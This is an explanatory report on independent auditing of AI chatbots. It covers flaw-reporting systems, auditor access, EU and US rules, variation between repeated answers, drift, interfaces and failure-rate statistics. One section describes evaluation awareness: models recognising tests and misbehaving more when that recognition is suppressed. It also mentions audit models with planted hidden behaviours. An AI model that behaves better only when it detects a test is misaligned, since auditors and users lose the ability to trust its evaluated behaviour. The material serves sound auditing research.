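A researcher who finds a fault also has to work out whom to tell. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard reports, company programmes that accept many kinds of fault, and better ways to pass reports on to everyone affected. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) describes how a central office could pass the reports on.

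For the asthma attack that ChatGPT Health underestimated, a standard report would give the product, the date, the exact message, how to repeat the test, and how often the fault appeared. The central office would send the report to OpenAI and to other companies whose chatbots might make the same mistake. It would then publish the report after a delay, which could be longer for sensitive faults.

Existing channels are badly suited to a physician who wants to report poor medical advice from a model. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Three of the four company channels accepted reports of security vulnerabilities, such as a way to steal data. Poor medical advice is a different kind of fault, so the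 physician might not know which form to use.

Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a form that produces one report for several recipients. They consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. Developers said they need to know which version of a model produced an answer and whether the answer came through a website, an app or another company's product. Outside auditors often can't see the version. The form could save auditors time, but it doesn't oblige a company to fix anything.

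### Why developers restrict access

Developers have good reasons to limit access to weights and internal records. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, and the thief can remove the safeguards. Anderljung and colleagues warn that even details of a model's training could help malicious groups build something similar. Competitors would want those details too, and records of use would expose users' private information.

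Casper and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risks of giving auditors more access. A company could let auditors run white-box tests over a remote connection while the weights stay on its own servers. The setup would need careful design, because some internal measurements would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. For fuller access, auditors could work in a secure room at the company. The International Atomic Energy Agency similarly sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear facilities. Auditors would also sign confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk to trade secrets than auditors do, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

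Companies also have a less respectable reason for caution, since deeper access could reveal poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage their reputation or expose them to lawsuits. The security argument is more convincing from a company that refuses to release its weights but accepts secure inspections than from one that refuses both.

### Legal powers and voluntary promises

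The EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers study risks to society by requesting data from very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and make their results freely available. If a request would endanger security or trade secrets, the company can ask for changes to it.

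These rules don't automatically cover chatbots. A service has to fit one of the Act's categories, and the European Commission has to designate it before the duty applies. A chatbot that searches the web somewhat resembles a search engine, but it is less clear that this category covers a conversation about a headache in which the chatbot doesn't search. Even where the rules apply, they provide data about a service and its risks, which is different from permission to examine a model's weights.

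The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance or investigate serious risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code. This could give an outside specialist deep access and independence from the developer, but only if the Commission chose to evaluate a model and appointed her. The Act does not give universities a general right to inspect models.

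As introduced in 2025, two California bills took other approaches. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems, with some protection from lawsuits for certified developers. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register could help a hospital choose an auditor, but it would not require a developer to give that auditor access to its records.

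The promises that companies made in September 2026 have less legal force. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for third-party evaluators embedded in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to this on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit describes the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable.

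An evaluator embedded in a company could see far more than one with a subscription, perhaps including a model before its release. But if the company can dismiss the embedded evaluator or must approve what they publish, they may be less independent than a physician who pays for her own account.

### Who pays and who decides

Anderljung and colleagues point out that whoever grants access can in effect veto an audit. A company can block a critical question without openly rejecting it by withholding the material needed to answer it. For example, Thomson Reuters initially refused to provide its Westlaw tool, so Magesh and colleagues tested a less suitable product.

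Payment creates a similar problem, since an auditor who wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. Anderljung and colleagues suggest having several independent teams examine the same model and rewarding those that expose flaws. Rewarding each flaw would encourage thoroughness, but it could also produce many minor complaints like those in Liu and Yang's study, and someone would have to check them all. A regulator or an independent fund could instead choose the auditors and pay them with money collected from developers, so that developers could not reward a favourable report with another contract.

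Publishing an audit's materials can partly make up for a conflict of interest. Several *AuditBench* researchers worked for Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and the agent they tested ran on an Anthropic model. But they released their models and software. This allowed another team to test 13 of the models and find that six did not clearly show their planted behaviour. Readers of a confidential audit can't check such details and have to trust the auditor.

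Developers also have a legitimate interest in when an audit is published. Security researchers usually tell a company about a fault and keep the details private for an agreed period, often 90 days, so that the company can fix it before attackers learn of it. Because the period is fixed, the company can't block publication permanently. This reasoning doesn't apply to every fault that specialists find. An attacker gains little from knowing that a chatbot underestimates how serious asthma can be, but a patient who reads about it may decide to call an ambulance.

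## Whether a result holds for the system people use

A patient who reads that ChatGPT Health underestimated asthma may be using a newer version than the one the physicians tested. She will also word her question differently, and the product may have stored notes about her from earlier chats. Any of these can change the answer, so an auditor has to work out how far a result applies to ordinary users.

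### Ten answers to the same question

Answers vary even when the version, the user and the question stay the same, because the model chooses each token partly at random. Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Unstable Intelligence* with 719 hypotheses from nine marketing and management journals. They asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether each hypothesis was true or false, and compared its answers with the published findings. They tested GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025.

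GPT-5 mini was right all ten times on 72.9 percent of the hypotheses and wrong all ten times on 13.9 percent. It changed its answer on the other 13.2 percent. Cicek and colleagues emphasise that the model gave at least one wrong answer on more than a quarter of the hypotheses, but on about half of those it was wrong every time. They advise managers to check an answer by asking the question several times, which would not have exposed these repeated errors.

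Overall, GPT-5 mini's answers were right 80 percent of the time. Someone who tossed a coin would get about half of the true-or-false questions right, so Cicek and colleagues adjusted for guessing with kappa, setting the agreement expected by chance at 0.5:

$$\frac{0.80 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.60$$

The model answered correctly on 80 percent of the business claims, which is 60 percent of the way from chance (50 percent) to a perfect score. HealthDay (2026) mistakenly reported this as a score of 60 percent on scientific or medical claims.

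A coin toss is also too easy a comparison. GPT-5 mini was right on only 16.4 percent of the hypotheses that the research had failed to support, so it could reach 80 percent overall only if at least 76 percent of the hypotheses had been supported. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76 percent. If chance agreement is calculated from the actual shares of "true" answers and supported hypotheses, kappa is at most about 0.23. The model answered "true" to most hypotheses, much as the older GPT models mostly said yes when linguists asked them about grammar.

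Longer answers can vary in what they leave out. *Evaluating sports nutrition advice provided by general-purpose large language models* asked five chatbots questions about nutrition for female marathon runners, repeating each question ten times. When asked about supplements, Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned caffeine in all ten answers, β-alanine in seven and nitrate in five, so a runner who asked once had about an even chance of not being told about nitrate.

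Repeating each question, as *AI Behavioral Science* recommends, makes an occasional fault easier to catch. If a chatbot gets a question wrong in one answer out of five, an auditor who asks once has an 80 percent chance of missing the fault. Asking ten times reduces that to about 11 percent.

### The same question on another day

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff graded answers to 22 questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive ones.

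The chatbots also made errors that a single day's test could have missed. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several answered 2022 on some days and 2025 on others, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

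The two errors probably have different causes. An update would more likely have changed the football answer once and left it changed, so answers that switch back and forth suggest random variation or differences in what the chatbot retrieved. A chatbot can also become wrong without changing, when the facts change. The answer about Starmer was correct until July, so an auditor would have marked it correct in June.

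Auditors call a change in a product's behaviour over time drift. In the best-known study of it, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. They first reported that its accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6 to 2.4 percent. But every number in that test was prime, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out. The March version had nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "not prime". When Chen and colleagues added numbers that weren't prime, the March version scored 84 percent and the June version 51 percent. GPT-4's behaviour had clearly changed, but the first figures greatly exaggerated its loss of ability.

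Chance can also look like drift. Suppose a chatbot has an independent 80 percent chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. Even without an update, two rounds of the test will differ by at least 8 points about one time in six. An auditor can estimate this variation by running the full test several times on the same day, then check whether scores differ more between months than within a day. The auditor can also run the same test on a downloaded model as a control. Its weights can't change, so a lasting shift in its score points to a change in the questions' correct answers, the software or the grading.

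If a company offers dated versions of a model through its programming interface, auditors can keep testing the same version until the company withdraws it. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o version used in the Oxford trial.

### Which model answered

Two people can also use different models on the same day under one product name. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began to choose automatically between a faster model and a slower one that reasons for longer. Sam Altman said the next day that the switching software had been broken for part of launch day, which had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The results of any ChatGPT tests run during those hours partly reflect that fault.

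Some products don't reveal which model they use. *Comparing five generative AI chatbots' answers to LLM-generated clinical questions* lists versions for ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok but not for Microsoft Copilot, because Copilot didn't specify its model. An auditor of such a product can name only the product and the date, and should not attribute the result to a particular model. Testing both free and paid accounts at several times of day would show whether the result depends on how the product allocates its models.

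### Interfaces, memory and search

Auditors often use an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts directly to a model. This is faster than typing into a website and usually allows more control. For example, an auditor can often change the temperature, which sets how random the choice of tokens is. But an API usually leaves out the app's own instructions and warnings, such as ChatGPT Health's crisis banner.

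Comparing one model through an API with another through a website can distort the results. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, researchers sent 100 patient questions to Gemini 2.0 Flash through its API and pasted the same questions into ChatGPT's website. If ChatGPT's answers were warmer, the cause could have been the model or the website's instructions about tone. The study still shows what each route produced, but it can't fully separate the effects of the models from those of the interfaces.

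Testing only through websites also limits what researchers can see and control. For *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots’ performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition*, researchers asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity to plan intravenous feeding for critically ill patients. They recorded the version, date and subscription, but the websites didn't let them see or set the temperature. An auditor who needs to test thousands of prompts could send them all through the API and then enter a random sample on the website. If the two sets of answers differ, the API results don't describe what the public sees.

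The researchers who compared emotional content switched off ChatGPT's memory and started a new session for each question. This stops one question from affecting the next, but many customers leave memory on. A man who has often discussed his anxiety with a chatbot might get different advice about chest pain than a man with a new account would. An auditor could test this by creating several accounts with different histories and asking the same question from each.

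Search adds variation that the auditor can't fully control. In the marathon study, Claude searched the web for the supplement question on only some runs. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims before and after publishing its fact checks. Some answers changed within days and cited the new article, but several models still gave misinformation. When a chatbot searches, the auditor should save the links and a copy of each page. Otherwise, nobody can later tell whether an error came from the source or from the chatbot misreading it.

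### When the model recognises a test

Needham and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83 and the human comparison group reached 0.92, where guessing would give 0.5. The models are from 2025, so the figures are probably a poor guide to current models.

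A chatbot can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. It may identify a medical exam question and still give the advice it would give a patient. To look for a change in behaviour, an auditor can present the same facts once as an exam question and once as an ordinary message. Different answers would not prove evaluation awareness, because having to choose from fixed options can change an answer for other reasons.

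White-box access, which lets researchers inspect and alter a model's internal activity, allows a more direct test. A researcher can find the activity that accompanies recognition of a test, suppress it and see whether the answers get worse. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found more misbehaviour in some of its tests. Outsiders with only a subscription can't do this, but they can use messages that real people have written, leave out exam-style instructions and spread sensitive cases among ordinary requests, as Vohra and Ravikiran did when they disguised their comparison of job applicants.

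### Fourteen months from test to publication

A product may also change while an audit awaits publication. In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each. Two experts in each subject rated the 250 answers and judged 49.6 percent problematic, including 19.6 percent rated highly problematic. The audit appeared in BMJ Open in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI launched GPT-5.

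BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reported the result in the present tense. It also quoted the researchers' statement that chatbots don't access real-time data by default. That generalisation was no longer safe in 2026, when some chatbots were citing Full Fact's articles within days of publication.

The 49.6 percent figure would not have described ordinary use even in February 2025, because Tiller and colleagues chose subjects with a lot of misinformation and wrote questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. One question asked how much raw milk to drink for its health benefits, according to The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope*. A good answer has to challenge the assumption that raw milk is healthier. The form of the question also mattered, since 40 of the 49 highly problematic answers came from open-ended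 prompts.

The rate of problematic answers in ordinary use depends on how common misleading questions are, just as the rate in the ChatGPT Health audit depends on how common emergencies are. BMJ Group reports that the researchers acknowledge their approach may have overstated the frequency of problematic answers. The audit is better evidence that the chatbots often gave problematic answers to misleading questions, which is relevant to people who already half believe a health myth.

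A later study of wrist injuries, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, found fewer problems. Of 44 answers from newer versions of four chatbots, 8 contained inaccurate or misleading statements, and none met the study's criterion for potentially harmful advice. This doesn't establish that chatbots have improved, because the questions and grading rules were different. A fair comparison would put Tiller and colleagues' questions to current products, then have experts grade the old and new answers together without knowing which were which.

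A result from an older model may still hold for a newer one. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 mini, accuracy on the business hypotheses rose by only 3.5 points, and the two models tended to get the same hypotheses wrong. But GPT-5 mini was not OpenAI's strongest model in 2025, so this is weak evidence about the best models. Researchers can release a preprint to make results available sooner, and repeat a sample of the test just before publication to see whether the main result has changed.

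### No failures in 300 trials

A recent, realistic test can still be too small to detect a rare fault. Suppose a chatbot passes 300 independent trials that represent ordinary use. If its failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^{300}$. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence, an auditor sets this chance to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

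After 300 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 percent. This comes from the rule of three, which puts the limit at roughly $3/n$ after $n$ trials without a failure, when $n$ is large. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but 300 clean trials can't establish that.

For a product that answers a million questions a day, a 1 percent failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, an auditor would need about three million trials without a failure. Few outside auditors could pay experts to grade that many answers, so they need other evidence about rare harms, such as targeted tests and records of use.

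The calculation assumes independent trials, but versions of one case, such as the asthma vignettes, are not independent. If an auditor makes 30 versions of each of ten cases, and all versions of a case succeed or fail together, the limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/10}$, or 26 percent, which would allow 260,000 failures a day. ChatGPT Health's perfect record on 128 responses to textbook emergencies has the same weakness, because the responses covered only four illnesses. The limit is 2.3 percent if all 128 responses count as independent trials, and 53 percent if each illness counts as one trial. The right figure lies between the two, depending on how similar the responses to each illness are.

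Asking one question 300 times is useful for setting an upper limit on the failure rate for that exact question, but it provides almost no information about other questions. A test of 300 different questions has a similar problem if they don't represent what users ask, or if the model recognises them as a test and behaves better than usual. In either case, the 1 percent limit applies to the test conditions, not to everyday use of the product.

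### What a report should record

Medical researchers have written guidelines for reporting such studies. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, covers studies of chatbots that give health advice or summarise medical evidence. It lists details that researchers should report, such as the model's version, the prompts, how they accessed the chatbot, and when and where they queried it. TRIPOD-LLM, which extends an older guideline for medical prediction models, is broader and covers developing and adapting language models for health care as well as testing them. It also lists technical details to report, such as the settings that control a model's output.

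The table combines their main requirements for an outside audit with the precautions described above.

| What to record | Why others need it |
|---|---|
| Product, model version if shown, and type of subscription | To check whether the tested system still exists |
| Website, app or API, with settings for memory, search and temperature | To recreate the conditions |
| Date and place of each query | To look for updates, news or local rules that could explain a change |
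| Exact prompts, and whether each had a new session | To repeat the test |
| How the auditor chose the cases, and how many are truly different | To judge what the failure rate applies to |
| Every answer from every repeat, with saved search results | To measure variation and regrade the answers |
| Grading rules, the graders' expertise and their level of agreement | To check the scores |

The right answer to a query may depend on where it is asked. Full Fact found that several chatbots presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Graders in Cardiff and London could reasonably mark the same answer differently unless the report states which nation's rules the user needed.

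Following a guideline doesn't fill every gap, since the researchers who couldn't identify Copilot's model had followed CHART. Saved answers partly make up for such gaps because other experts can regrade them after a company has withdrawn the product and nobody can generate new ones. In *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, Full Fact promises to publish the benchmark's results in full.

The conclusion should also state the test conditions, since many readers will see nothing else. In *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, researchers rated five chatbots on safety, accuracy and other qualities, and Gemini scored best overall. They limit this result to single questions asked in English in April 2026 and warn readers not to treat it as a permanent ranking.
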